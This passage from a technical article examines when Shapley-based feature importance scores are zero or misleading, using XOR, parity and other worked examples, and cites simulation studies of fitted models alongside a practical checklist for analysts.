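In finite samples, null-independent features rarely score exactly zero and can score far from it. Pries and colleagues give the example of five features and a target, all independent and uniform on ten values. The features have 100,000 possible combinations. In a much smaller sample, hardly any combination occurs twice, so the five features together nearly always identify the row and thus the target. The population scores are all 0, but the scores computed from the sample are about 0.2 each.

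### Testing the two ends is not enough

A feature among 20 has 524,288 coalitions to join, so checking them all takes a lot of computation. Checking only whether the feature is informative alone and whether it adds anything to all the others covers every coalition when there are two features, but with n features those two checks cover only 2/n of the weight.

We can add a third feature, Q, to XOR, where Q is a copy of X1 that is randomly flipped 10% of the time. Without X2, X1 and Q give no information about Y, alone or together. Once X1 and X2 are known, Y is fixed, so Q adds nothing. But Q helps predict Y when only X2 is known, because Y equals X2 XOR Q with probability 0.9. The best prediction is then 0.9 or 0.1, either way 0.4 from the mean, so X2 and Q together explain 0.4²/0.25 = 0.64 of the variance.

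| Coalition S | v(S) | v(S) with Q added | Gain of Q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| X1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1/6 |
| X1 and X2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Q scores 0.64/6, or about 0.107. X1 scores 1/6 + 0.36/3, or about 0.287, and X2 gets the remaining 0.607. The Berkelmans-Pries dependency gives similar scores of 0.133 for Q, 0.233 for X1 and 0.633 for X2.

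Q passes both an independence test against Y and a conditional independence test given X1 and X2, even with unlimited data. Its positive score is still correct because Q can partly stand in for X1, which would be useful to know if X1 were expensive to measure. The full model doesn't need Q, but we can tell this from Q's last-in gain of zero, not from its score.

### Zero under one payoff, positive under another

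Suppose a gauge gives a reading X2 of 0 or 1, and a warning light X1 comes on when the gauge is broken. X1 and X2 are independent fair bits. When the light is off (X1 = 0), Y equals the reading. When it is on (X1 = 1), Y is a fair coin toss independent of the reading.

The light alone gives no information about Y. The reading alone is right 75% of the time, because it is always right when the gauge works and right half the time when it doesn't. With both, the user knows which readings to trust, but the best guess is still right only 75% of the time.

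| Payoff | X1 alone | X2 alone | Both | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkelmans-Pries dependency | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gain in accuracy of the best guess | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Share of variance explained | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0 | 0.189 | 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.344 |

The light is null-independent under the first two payoffs but not under the other two, for the reason given in step 1 of the proof. After a reading of 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.75. The light changes this to 1 if the gauge is working and 0.5 if it is broken. Neither is below the overall rate of 0.5, so the average distance from that rate stays at 0.25. The Berkelmans-Pries dependency changes when a feature is added only if the feature sometimes moves a probability to the other side of the overall rate. Mutual information and explained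 variance also depend on how far apart the probabilities are.

Whether it's safe to remove the light depends on what the predictions are for. Someone who has to guess every time loses no accuracy. Someone who may decline to guess can use the light to answer half the time and always be right, but without it, a quarter of their answers are wrong. A forecaster who reports probabilities loses 0.31 bits of information per case when the light is removed.

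Pries and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call a "counterintuitive dependency case". Their X1 and X2 are fair bits, and Y is 1 with probability 3/4 when X2 = 0. When X2 = 1, the probability is 3/8 if X1 = 0 and 1/8 if X1 = 1. The dependency is 0.5 with X2 alone and still 0.5 with both, although X1 clearly sharpens the prediction. They write that they are unsure how this affects the scores, and they suggest trying another distance or a conditional version of the dependency. X1's score is too low but not zero, since X1 alone has a dependency of 0.125 and so scores 0.0625. The warning light does score zero, which makes it a counterexample to their comment that a feature with no contribution can be removed because it "has no effect on the target variable".

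A feature can score zero under accuracy even if it is informative on its own. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and a binary marker divides them into two equal groups, one with a 9% risk and the other with a 1% risk. The best guess for everyone is still "no disease", so the marker, as the only feature, scores zero under accuracy. Its Berkelmans-Pries dependency is 0.08/0.19, or about 0.42. The proof that a zero score implies marginal independence requires a payoff that is zero only for independent features, so it doesn't apply to accuracy.

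### Gains that cancel

The payoff of a local score can go up or down as more values become known, so *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) requires global payoffs to be monotone but not local ones.

Exact cancellation can occur even with a function of two bits. Suppose the bits are fair and independent, and let f(1,1) = 0, f(1,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 1 and f(0,0) = 0. Consider the input (1,1).

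| Known before x1 | Expected output before | Expected output after | Gain of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| x2 = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The local score of x1 is (0.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0, even though changing x1 from 1 to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1. On average, x1 = 1 raises the output by 0.5, but its interaction with x2 = 1 has an effect of −1. The Shapley value assigns half of that effect to x1, which cancels the 0.5.

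In the cases (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), x1 scores 0, 1, 0 and −1. When the features are independent, a local score of zero in every possible case shows that the function doesn't depend on the feature. This is because the feature's own effect and its shares of the interactions are uncorrelated across the population, so they can't cancel everywhere. A global score such as the Shapley effect avoids the problem of cancellation in individual cases. The variance of f is 1.5. On its own, x1 explains 0.25 of this, and it adds 1.25 after x2, so its Shapley effect is the average of the two, 0.75, or half of the total.

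Cancellation also occurs in yes-or-no classifiers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares local Shapley scores with a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, where dropping any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. For the Shapley scores, the payoff of a set of features is the classifier's average output over all inputs that match the set's known values, with every input equally likely.

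One of their functions has four binary features. Its output is 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, if x2, x3 and x4 are all 1, or if x1 and x3 are 1 while x4 is 0. At (0, 0, 1, 1) the output is 0. Two minimal sets of feature values guarantee that output: x1 = 0 with x2 = 0, and x2 = 0 with x4 = 1. Features 1, 2 and 4 are therefore relevant, and feature 3 is irrelevant. The formula for feature 4 gives four nonzero gains.

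| Known before x4 | Average output before | Average output after | Gain of x4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | +1/8 |
| x2 | 1/8 | 0 | −1/8 |
| x1 and x3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |

All four coalitions have weight 1/12, so the relevant feature 4 scores exactly 0. The irrelevant feature 3 scores 1/12.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with misleading scores of this kind exist for any number of features above two or three. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs classifiers in which each non-empty coalition has a partner that cancels its effect on a relevant feature's score, and others in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. These proofs show that a local score of zero doesn't guarantee that a feature is irrelevant, but they don't show how often cancellation happens in trained models, where exact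 ties between gains may be rare. The nonzero score for feature 3 is a weaker objection, because changing x3 does change this function's output for some inputs, and Shapley scores guarantee nothing about minimal sets.

If the function never uses feature i, the score of i is zero as long as the payoff fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. *The Explanation Game* (2019) proves this for inputs that combine some values from the case being explained with the rest from a reference case. The function's output is the same whichever case supplies the value of i, so every gain from adding i is zero, and so is its score.

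### Five meanings of irrelevance

A feature can be irrelevant in several senses, which a score of zero may or may not establish. Raskutti and colleagues define each sense as a null, a statement about the population that holds when the feature is irrelevant in that sense. Besides the marginal and conditional nulls, they define a risk-based null, which holds if removing the feature doesn't increase the lowest expected loss that a chosen class of models can reach. The functional null holds if the prediction function never depends on the feature. The causal null holds if intervening to change the feature doesn't change the target's distribution.

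If the flipped copy Q is only a noisy recording of X1, it satisfies all five and still has a positive score. Q is uninformative alone and redundant given the rest. It is unnecessary in any model once X1 and X2 are available, the XOR function doesn't use it, and changing the recording doesn't change Y.

Conversely, a feature can affect the outcome and still score zero. Suppose a thermostat sets the heating, H, to exactly offset the cold outside, C. The indoor temperature is 20 + H − C plus random noise, which is 20 plus noise because H always equals C. H and C give no information about the indoor temperature, alone or together, so both score zero under any payoff based on how well the best model can predict. But the formula uses H, and turning the heating off would make the room colder.

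| | XOR bit | Flipped copy Q | Heating H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal null | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional null | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-based null, unrestricted models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Functional null | No | Yes | No |
| Causal null | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of explained variance | 0.5 | 0.107 | 0 |

(For H there is no variance to explain, so the 0 stands for the unscaled score.)

The causal entry for XOR follows from the definition, which compares distributions. Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability whichever value X1 is set to. The entry may be surprising, since flipping either bit always changes Y. Raskutti and colleagues themselves class the features of a parity dataset as causally relevant, which would fit a definition that holds the other features fixed during the intervention.

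A feature that scores zero under mutual information is independent of the target Y given every coalition of the other features, including the empty coalition (the marginal null) and the coalition of all the others (the conditional null). A zero under explained variance means only that the feature never changes the mean of Y. Suppose X is 1 or 3, and Y is X or −X depending on a fair coin toss. The mean of Y is 0 for either value of X, so X scores zero under explained variance, even though it determines the absolute value of Y. For a binary target, the two zeros mean the same thing, because the mean determines the whole distribution.

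Raskutti and colleagues prove a matching result, that the risk-based null coincides with the conditional null if the class of models contains the true conditional distribution and the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise it. Cross-entropy meets the condition on the loss, but squared loss does not because it identifies only the mean.

With a restricted class of models, the two nulls can differ. In an example from the same paper, X1 is uniform between −1 and 1, X2 is the square of X1, and Y equals X2. Given X1, X2 is redundant, but a linear model without X2 can't recover it from X1. With linear models, X1 adds nothing whether or not X2 is already included, so X1 scores 0 and X2 scores 1. With unrestricted models, either feature alone predicts Y exactly and each scores 1/2, so the zero for X1 is due to the restriction to linear models.

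The risk-based null concerns only the last-in gain, so a feature can satisfy it and still score above zero. Raskutti and colleagues illustrate this with a chain where X1 affects X2, X2 affects X3, and X3 affects Y, and each step adds independent noise. If X1 and each noise term have variance 1, then X1, X2 and X3 individually explain 1, 2 and 3 units of Y's variance, and a coalition explains as much as its member closest to Y. X1 gains 1 unit if it enters first and nothing otherwise, so it scores 1/3 of a unit out of a total of 3. It satisfies the conditional and risk-based nulls but not the causal one, because changing X1 would change Y through X2 and X3.

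MinShap replaces the average gain in the Shapley value with the smallest gain. In the chain, it gives X1 a score of zero, which is the desired result when testing the risk-based null. MinShap is reliable for this test only if a feature that adds nothing to a coalition still adds nothing after other features join it. XOR violates this condition, so MinShap gives both bits a score of zero even though removing either one makes prediction impossible.

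A feature with no causal connection to the target can also fail to be null-independent. Harel and colleagues describe a researcher who predicts cancer from chewing gum and earache but has no data on smoking. Smokers chew more gum, and doctors recommend gum for earache. Earache is independent of cancer, but among people who chew gum, those without an earache are more likely to be smokers. Earache therefore adds information once gum is in the coalition, which gives earache a positive score.

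### When independence and zero coincide

Raskutti and colleagues prove that if a feature is independent of all the others taken together, the conditional null implies the marginal null. Under the conditional null, the distribution of Y given the other features doesn't depend on this one. Averaging over the others can't introduce a dependence, because their distribution is the same whatever this feature's value. The paper also uses XOR to show that the marginal null doesn't imply the conditional null, and notes that this implication needs an additional condition that rules out interactions.

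For explained variance, that condition makes marginal independence sufficient for a score of zero. Suppose the features are independent and the regression function, the mean of Y given all the features, is additive:

E[Y | X1, ..., Xn] = g1(X1) + ... + gn(Xn)

Feature i then has the same gain over every coalition, as in the example Y = 3A + 2B + C, so its score is that gain, Var(gi). If Xi is independent of Y, the mean of Y is the same for every value of Xi, so gi is constant and the score is zero.

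A score of zero makes gi constant, so Xi doesn't affect the mean of Y. This is weaker than full independence, but if Y is binary, or is the regression function plus noise that is independent of all the features, then Xi is independent of Y exactly when its score is zero.

The result depends on two main conditions, independent features and additivity. It fails for XOR, which meets only the independence condition, and for the two-microphone example, which meets only the additivity condition. The additivity condition can be weaker than the formula suggests, since the other features may interact with each other as long as the feature in question doesn't interact with any of them.

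An analyst can rarely verify these conditions from the scores alone. Raskutti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, the marginal and causal nulls coincide when an experimenter assigns a feature at random. A randomised XOR bit satisfies both nulls but still scores 1/2.

### A zero is not a test result

A hypothesis test checks whether the data are incompatible with a null hypothesis. In *SHAP-XRT*, Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) connect such tests to local Shapley scores for a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1. For a feature j and a coalition C, they fix the features in C at their values in the case being explained and draw the rest from their distribution given those values. The null for that coalition is that the distribution of the model's output stays the same when j is also fixed. Their global null for j is that this holds for every coalition, so it is a local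 counterpart of null-independence.

The coalition null is stricter than a gain of zero, because the gain compares only the mean outputs. Feature j might change the spread of the output without changing its mean.

To carry out the test, the analyst computes the output with j fixed and compares it with K outputs computed without fixing j. The p-value is essentially the share of those K outputs that are at least as large. Teneggi and colleagues then combine the p-values for all coalitions, using the Shapley weights and multiplying the result by 2 to keep it valid. They prove that the expected value of this combined p-value is at most

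2 × (1 − K/(K + 1) × φ(j))

where φ(j) is the local Shapley score. With a score of 0 the bound is 2, which is no information, since a p-value can't exceed 1. Even with very large K, the bound says nothing until the score exceeds 0.5, and it falls to 0.05 only when the score reaches 0.975.

The same applies to individual gains. At a 5% significance level with large K, a gain above 0.95 means a rejection is expected from this one-sided test, and a gain below about −0.22 means one is not. Teneggi and colleagues call gains between these thresholds, including zero, noninformative.

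XOR shows how much evidence the score can leave out. When Y = 1, each bit has a local score of +0.25, so the bound is at least 1.5. The global null is false, because once X2 is known, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 without X1 fixed, but is always 1 with X1 fixed. A test that compares single outputs won't detect this reliably either, since about half of the comparison outputs are also 1 and the p-value is about 0.5. If the test compares averages over many draws instead, the average is 1 with X1 fixed and close to 0.5 without X1 fixed. With K = 99, the p-value for this coalition is then 0.01, although the score of X1 is still 0.25.

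## Checking that the model and the estimator can see the interaction

An XOR bit can have a fitted score of zero even though its population score is 1/2, and a feature unrelated to the target can have a fitted score well above zero. The payoff is the first thing to check, because checking it takes no data. The model, the sampling of orderings and the number of rows come next.

### Payoffs that miss interactions

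Some payoffs can't capture an interaction. Linear R², for instance, is the share of the target's variance that the best formula of the form a + bX1 + cX2 explains. In XOR, the bits are independent and each has zero covariance with Y, so the best formula sets b and c to zero and always predicts 1/2. All four coalitions have a payoff of 0, so both bits score 0, and more data won't change that.

Curved relationships cause the same problem. Fryer and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations of Y = 2X2² + 4X3² + 6X4² + 8X5², with each feature uniform between −1 and 1. X4 accounts for 30% of the variance of Y, but a straight-line fit on X4 explained only about 0.4%, because X4's contribution is high at both ends of its range and low in the middle. Shapley scores based on linear R² also missed the dependence.

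An analyst can repair linear R² for XOR by adding a column for the product X1X2, since Y = X1 + X2 − 2X1X2 is linear in the three columns. The total payoff rises to 1, but the product column gets 0.61 and each bit gets only 0.19. If the bits are coded −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, the product column gets the whole payoff and the bits still get 0. It is safer to treat the three columns as one player, or to choose another payoff.

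A quick way to test a payoff is to compute it on the four rows of the XOR table, once with no features and once with both bits. If the results are equal, the Shapley values of the two bits sum to zero.

### Models that have not learned the interaction

The payoffs in SHAP and SAGE can reflect interactions, but only those the model has learned. If a model predicts 1/2 for every XOR case, both methods give each bit a score of zero.

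Some models can't represent XOR. If a model adds a function of X1 to a function of X2, its outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as its outputs for (0,1) and (1,0). The model therefore can't give low outputs for the first two cases and high outputs for the other two, as XOR requires. Linear and logistic regression without product terms have this limit, and so do boosted ensembles of trees with one split each.

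Deeper decision trees can represent XOR but may not find it. The usual algorithm is greedy, meaning it chooses the split that reduces the error most at each step. Splitting first on either X1 or X2 leaves both halves evenly divided between Y = 0 and Y = 1, so neither split reduces the error. An algorithm that requires each split to reduce the error stops there. One that splits on X1 anyway can then remove all the error by splitting each half on X2.

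In a random sample, the halves are rarely exactly even, and a tiny chance imbalance can be enough to start the tree. This helps less when there are many features. With 100 binary features, 98 of them noise, the probability that an XOR bit gives the largest chance improvement is only about 2%, and each split on noise leaves fewer rows for the next. The search is easier if the XOR bits are slightly unfair, because at least one of them then has a real first-in gain.

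Greedy trees learn XOR well when the two bits are the only features. In the XOR simulation by Fryer and colleagues, the XGBoost classifier easily reached perfect validation accuracy, but its built-in importance measure assigned all the importance to one bit.

| Measure | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Shapley score based on distance correlation | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Pairwise dependence (four measures) | 0 | 0 |
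| XGBoost trained on one bit only | 0 | 0 |
| XGBoost's built-in importance | 1 | 0 |

The last row is misleading even though the classifier has learned the rule. XGBoost's built-in importance, also called "gain", adds up the improvements from the splits on a feature. The first split on an XOR bit brings almost no improvement and the second brings nearly all of it, so the credit goes to whichever bit the trees use second. A Shapley score avoids this because each bit comes second in half of the orderings.

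SHAP scores also depend on the model's confidence. If the 3.19 is in log-odds, as seems likely, the two bits together move the output by 6.38, which corresponds to a probability of 99.8%. Further training could raise both scores without changing the accuracy.

A model can also learn an interaction only partly. Suppose it predicts 0.75 when the XOR bits differ and 0.25 when they match. The average size of each bit's SHAP score falls from 0.25 to 0.125, in proportion to the predictions' distance from 0.5. Each bit's SAGE score under squared error falls only from 0.125 to 0.094, because the model still removes three-quarters of the error.

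Residuals, the differences between the target and the predictions, can reveal an interaction that the model missed. Fryer and colleagues fitted a linear regression to data from Y = X1 + X2 + 5X3X4X5 plus a little noise, where X4 and X5 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and the other features are standard normal. With unlimited data, this regression would give X3 a coefficient of 1.25, its average effect, and would give X4 and X5 coefficients of zero.

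They computed Shapley scores based on distance correlation for the target, for the model's predictions and for the residuals. The predictions depended more on X3 than the target did, and less on X4 and X5. The residuals had positive scores for all three features. After they added the three-way product to the regression, the scores for the predictions no longer differed significantly from those for the target.

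### Parity hidden among many features

Neural networks can easily represent XOR, but finding the relevant bits among many others can take a lot of computation. Learning theorists study this as the sparse parity problem, in which the target is the parity of k out of n fair bits and the learner doesn't know which k. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) treats it as a model case of learning a joint dependence on several features.

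A small network can compute the parity of k bits because parity depends only on how many of them equal 1, a number from 0 to k. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses this fact to build a network with only k + 1 threshold units.

In principle, very few rows are enough too. If the labels contain no errors, a wrong set of bits agrees with the target in any given row with probability 1/2. There are about 75 million ways to choose five bits from 100, but after 34 rows, the expected number of wrong sets that still fit is about 0.004. In general, finding k bits among n takes about k log n rows.

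The right set of bits is hard to find. Most training methods work with averages over many rows, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why these carry so little information about a parity. If we code the bits as −1 and +1, the parity of a set of bits is their product, up to sign. The average of the target times the product of a candidate set is 1 or −1 if the set is exactly right, and 0 if even one bit is wrong. A set with no correct bits also gives 0, so a learner can't tell when it is close.

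The formal version of this argument assumes a learner that can make only statistical queries, which return approximate averages. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* shows that such a learner needs at least on the order of nᵏ queries to learn sparse parity. According to *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), many common learning algorithms can be described this way, including noisy variants of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

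An algorithm that uses individual rows can do much better on clean data. Each row gives one equation modulo 2 about which bits belong to the parity, so Gaussian elimination can find them quickly. If some labels are wrong, some of the equations are false and this method fails. For noisy sparse parities, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that every known algorithm takes time n raised to a power that grows in proportion to k.

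An XOR pair is a mild case, because the number of rows needed to learn a parity rises steeply with k, the number of bits in the parity. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) says that a two-bit parity needs a number of rows roughly proportional to n, the total number of bits. For k bits, it translates the statistical query bound into at least the order of nᵏ⁻¹ rows. If n = 100 and we ignore constants, that is about 100 rows for a pair but 100 million for a five-bit parity. The paper also cites a conjecture that the optimal number of rows for larger k is of order n to the power k/2, which would be 100,000 rows for five bits.

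Wider networks can reduce the number of rows required. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* proves that a learner can succeed with a wide network and few rows, a narrow network and many rows, or something in between. But a low score from a well-trained network is better evidence against a two-way interaction than against a five-way one.

### Experiments with fitted models

Raskutti and colleagues tested importance methods on two designs. Each dataset had 18 features, made up of three interacting pairs and twelve noise features. In the grouped-parity design, each pair contributed the product of its features' signs to the target, which is equivalent to XOR. In the product design, each pair contributed the product of two normally distributed features. A feature in the product design is uncorrelated with the target but not independent of it, because the target varies more when the feature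 is far from zero.

The authors generated seven datasets at each of three sizes (50, 500 and 5,000 rows), and their main results are for 500 rows. Correlation failed to credit the six relevant features in either design. Permutation importance did, which makes sense because shuffling one XOR bit makes a correct model wrong half the time. But the authors computed permutation importance with the true function, so this result doesn't show whether a fitted model would have learned the interactions.

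Their performance measure, the share of total importance that goes to the noise features, also favours methods that use the true function. The true function doesn't use those features, so their permutation importance is exactly zero, and the result is perfect if the other features have any nonzero importance, however small.

LOCO (leave one covariate out) should have worked in theory. It refits the model without one feature and measures how much the error rises, which estimates the feature's last-in gain. In the population this gain is large, because removing either feature in a pair eliminates the pair's whole contribution, which is a third of the explainable variance.

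LOCO failed in practice because the fitted models didn't capture the interactions accurately. The models were gradient-boosted trees trained on 350 of the 500 rows, and the 18 features form 153 possible pairs. If the full model hasn't learned the interaction between two features, leaving one of them out doesn't raise the error, so LOCO can't detect the interaction.

MinShap gave zero to every feature in both designs, as it does for plain XOR, so better models wouldn't have helped. SAGE averages over the same coalitions and also used boosted trees, so it too depends on whether the trees learn the interactions. The paper's comments on SAGE are about a different design, with chains of features.

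Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared importance scores across six learners. Two were tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, which are pretrained and use labelled rows given as input to predict the labels of new rows without further training. Three were boosted-tree programs, and the last was elastic net, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

In their interaction-only design, the target was a sum of products of independent terms plus noise, so no feature could improve the prediction alone. The datasets had 200 or 1,000 rows and 10 or 50 features. Some relevant features had a partner or stand-in, with a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. They simulated 50 datasets for each combination of settings.

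| Learner | Explainable variance captured | Relevant features found with LOCO | Relevant features found with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 73% | 0.819 | 0.956 |
| TabICLv2 | 67% | 0.815 | 0.948 |
| CatBoost | 50% | 0.829 | 0.953 |
| LightGBM | 35% | 0.805 | 0.923 |
| XGBoost | 31% | 0.789 | 0.889 |
| Elastic net | −1% | 0.365 | 0.362 |

Noise makes up 20% of the target's variance, so the first column of figures shows how much of the other 80% was captured. The last two columns show what share of the top-ranked features was relevant, counting as many top-ranked features as there were relevant ones. A feature is relevant for LOCO if its last-in gain is positive, and for SAGE if its population Shapley score is positive. The SAGE figures cover only the datasets with 10 features, because larger ones required too much computation.

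Elastic net predicted slightly worse than a constant. Its SAGE ranking was no better than a random one, which would find about 37% of the relevant features. A low score from a model that predicts this poorly is not evidence that a feature is unimportant.

The boosted trees captured only a third to a half of the explainable variance on average, yet they identified nearly as many relevant features as the foundation models. A model can evidently identify the features in an interaction without predicting the interaction well. Ranking the features correctly was harder, with rank correlations between SAGE scores and population scores of 0.59 to 0.70 for the boosted trees and 0.72 to 0.74 for the foundation models.

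More accurate predictions didn't always mean better rankings. With 1,000 rows, 50 features and correlations of 0.9, LOCO found an average of 75% of the relevant features with CatBoost, 67% with TabPFN-3 and 57% with TabICLv2, although CatBoost captured less variance than either foundation model. All these results used information that an analyst wouldn't normally have, namely the number of relevant features and, for SAGE, the exact distribution of the features.

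### Sampling the orderings

Once a model has learned an XOR interaction, estimating the scores is comparatively easy. With many features there are too many coalitions to evaluate, so software often samples random orderings and averages the gains. An XOR bit's partner comes before it in half of all orderings, so ten random orderings miss the interaction with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

In each ordering, the bit gains either 0 or the full payoff, with equal probability. The standard error after m orderings is therefore 0.5/√m of the payoff, or 0.05 after 100 orderings. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used 128 to 1,024 orderings for SAGE, so sampling orderings would give an XOR bit a standard error between 0.044 and 0.016. Pairing each ordering with its reverse removes this error for XOR, because the partner comes first in exactly one of the two.

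Detecting a larger parity requires sampling more orderings. A bit in a five-bit parity has a gain in only a fifth of the orderings, so a random sample of ten misses the gain 11% of the time.

Estimators that sample mostly small coalitions can have more trouble detecting the interaction. With 100 features, a random coalition of five others contains the partner only about 5% of the time. If the estimator doesn't correct for sampling too few large coalitions, it will underestimate the score.

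### Importance from too few rows

In the example from Pries and colleagues, five unrelated features with ten possible values each score about 0.2 apiece in a small sample. This false importance shrinks slowly as the sample grows. The scores are expected values under the Berkelmans-Pries dependency if each of the 100,000 combinations of feature values occurs equally often.

| Rows per combination | Total rows | Apparent dependency on all five features | Score per feature |
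|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 10,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

With ten rows per combination, each target value should appear about once, but by chance it often appears twice or not at all. These chance differences raise the measured dependency. Single features have the same problem in smaller samples. With 1,000 rows, each value of a feature covers about 100 rows, so one unrelated feature has an apparent dependency of about 0.13.

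Measuring the payoff on new rows removes this upward bias, but a model that has memorised unrelated data predicts new rows worse than a constant does, so its payoff is negative. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen found such errors when they trained models on single features from the interaction-only data, where the correct importance is zero. The summed absolute importance of all the features, divided by the target's variance, was 0.07 for TabPFN-3 and 0.32 for TabICLv2, but between 1.7 and 6.5 for the boosted trees.

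Part of this gap may come from how the authors tuned their models. They chose the number of trees and other settings using all the features, then reused those settings for models with one feature, which can make such models overfit. Refitting a model for each coalition to compute Shapley scores carries the same risk, so an analyst who does this should tune the settings separately for small and large coalitions.

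Computing SHAP scores on new rows doesn't solve the problem, because the scores describe the model's predictions and don't use the target. If a model has memorised noise, the noise features can have large SHAP scores on new rows too.

### Both errors across 468 methods

Pries and colleagues tested 468 methods, which came from 196 base methods, some of them combined with several models each. The full counts cover both false zeros and false importance.

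| Requirement | Passed | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each XOR bit scores 0.5 | 13 | 421 | 34 |
| No feature scores zero unless it is null-independent | 97 | 370 | 1 |
| Every null-independent feature scores zero | 283 | 184 | 1 |

AdaBoost's built-in importance was zero for every feature in three of the four datasets based on XOR, probably because the software builds AdaBoost by default from trees with a single split, which can't represent XOR. By contrast, a method based on a support vector machine gave 0.5 to every feature in datasets where all the features were null-independent.

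Random forest importances from the same software as AdaBoost added up to the correct total on every dataset except those where the total should have been zero. The software rescales these importances to add up to 1, so even a forest trained on noise appears to have important features. An analyst should check the original total before relying on a rescaled score.

The required score of 0.5 on XOR comes from the authors' own method, so the 421 failures include methods that detect the interaction but use a different scale. The other two requirements depend less on scale, but a method whose scores are all very small could still be counted as giving zero.

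The authors also used default settings for every method, ran each once, and stopped any run that took more than an hour. Many of the 468 methods share a base method, so the counts overstate the number of independent approaches.

The datasets also contained each combination of values equally often, unlike a random sample. This rules out false importance from chance associations, but it removes the slight imbalances that can lead a greedy tree to make its first split. That may be why some tree-based methods failed on XOR here while XGBoost succeeded on the random sample used by Fryer and colleagues.

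### A checklist for fitted scores

Four checks can find most of these problems without knowledge of the true distribution.

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out rows and compare it with that of an additive model, such as boosted trees with one split each. If the full model is no more accurate, there is no sign that it has learned a useful interaction, and a low score is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

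2. Plant an XOR pair in the data. For a numerical target, add two columns of random fair bits, then add c to the target when the bits differ and subtract c when they match. This adds c² to the target's variance, so each planted bit should have a Shapley effect of c²/2. Refit the model and compute the scores, then repeat with smaller values of c until the planted bits are indistinguishable from noise. A real pair with a weaker effect than that could also go unnoticed. Because the planted bits are independent of the other features, this check says little about correlated features, and a larger parity needs a separate test.

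3. Shuffle the target column and repeat the whole procedure, including the tuning. Shuffling breaks every real link to the features, so any importance that remains comes from the method or the sample size. In the example with five ten-valued features, the shuffled data would also give each feature about 0.2. If a score from the real data is higher than the same feature's score in all of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01. The null hypothesis is that the target is unrelated to all the features together, so a rejection doesn't prove that this particular feature matters.

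4. Fit the model several times with different random seeds and different subsets of the rows, and report the spread of the scores as well as the average. XGBoost's built-in importance for XOR can switch from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, so its average could look correct even though every single fit is misleading. Pries and colleagues ran one random forest method twice on the same data, and the first feature's score changed from 12.1 to 11.4. Stable scores can still be wrong, since a linear model will give both XOR bits a score near zero every time.

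## Finding out why a feature scored high

A feature can score 0.5 out of a total of 1 for several different reasons. In XOR, neither feature explains any of the target's variance without the other. With duplicates, both features and the target equal the same fair bit. In the additive case, the target is the sum of two independent features with equal variances.

| Relationship | First-in gain | Last-in gain | Score of each feature |
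|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Duplicates | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Additive, independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two features, each feature's score is the average of its first-in and last-in gains, and this average is the same in all three cases. Looking at the two gains separately shows which case applies. The last-in gain, which is the loss from removing the feature, is all of the two features' combined gain in XOR, none of it with duplicates and half of it in the additive case.

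An analyst should therefore report the first-in gain and the last-in gain with the Shapley score. The two gains take little computation, because n features need only 2n + 2 payoffs: one for the empty coalition, one for each feature alone, one for each set that leaves out a single feature, and one for the full set. With 20 features, that is 42 of the 1,048,576 possible payoffs.

### Gains by coalition size

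With more than two features, the score also depends on the coalitions between the empty one and the one containing all the other features. Every coalition size has the same total weight, so the score is the unweighted average of the feature's mean gains at each size.

Suppose the target is the sum of two independent parts. The first is a feature A with variance 1. The second depends on two fair bits, B and C. It equals √2 when they match and −√2 when they differ, so its variance is 2. The payoff is the variance explained, which is 3 for all three features together.

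| Feature | First-in gain | Mean gain over one other feature | Last-in gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adding B to A gains nothing and adding it to C gains 2, so B's mean gain when added to one other feature is 1. All three features have the same score, but a plot of mean gain against coalition size is flat for A and rises for B and C.

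A copy of A makes A's line fall.

| Feature | Over none | Over one | Over two | Over three | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, or its copy | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B or C | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 | 1 |

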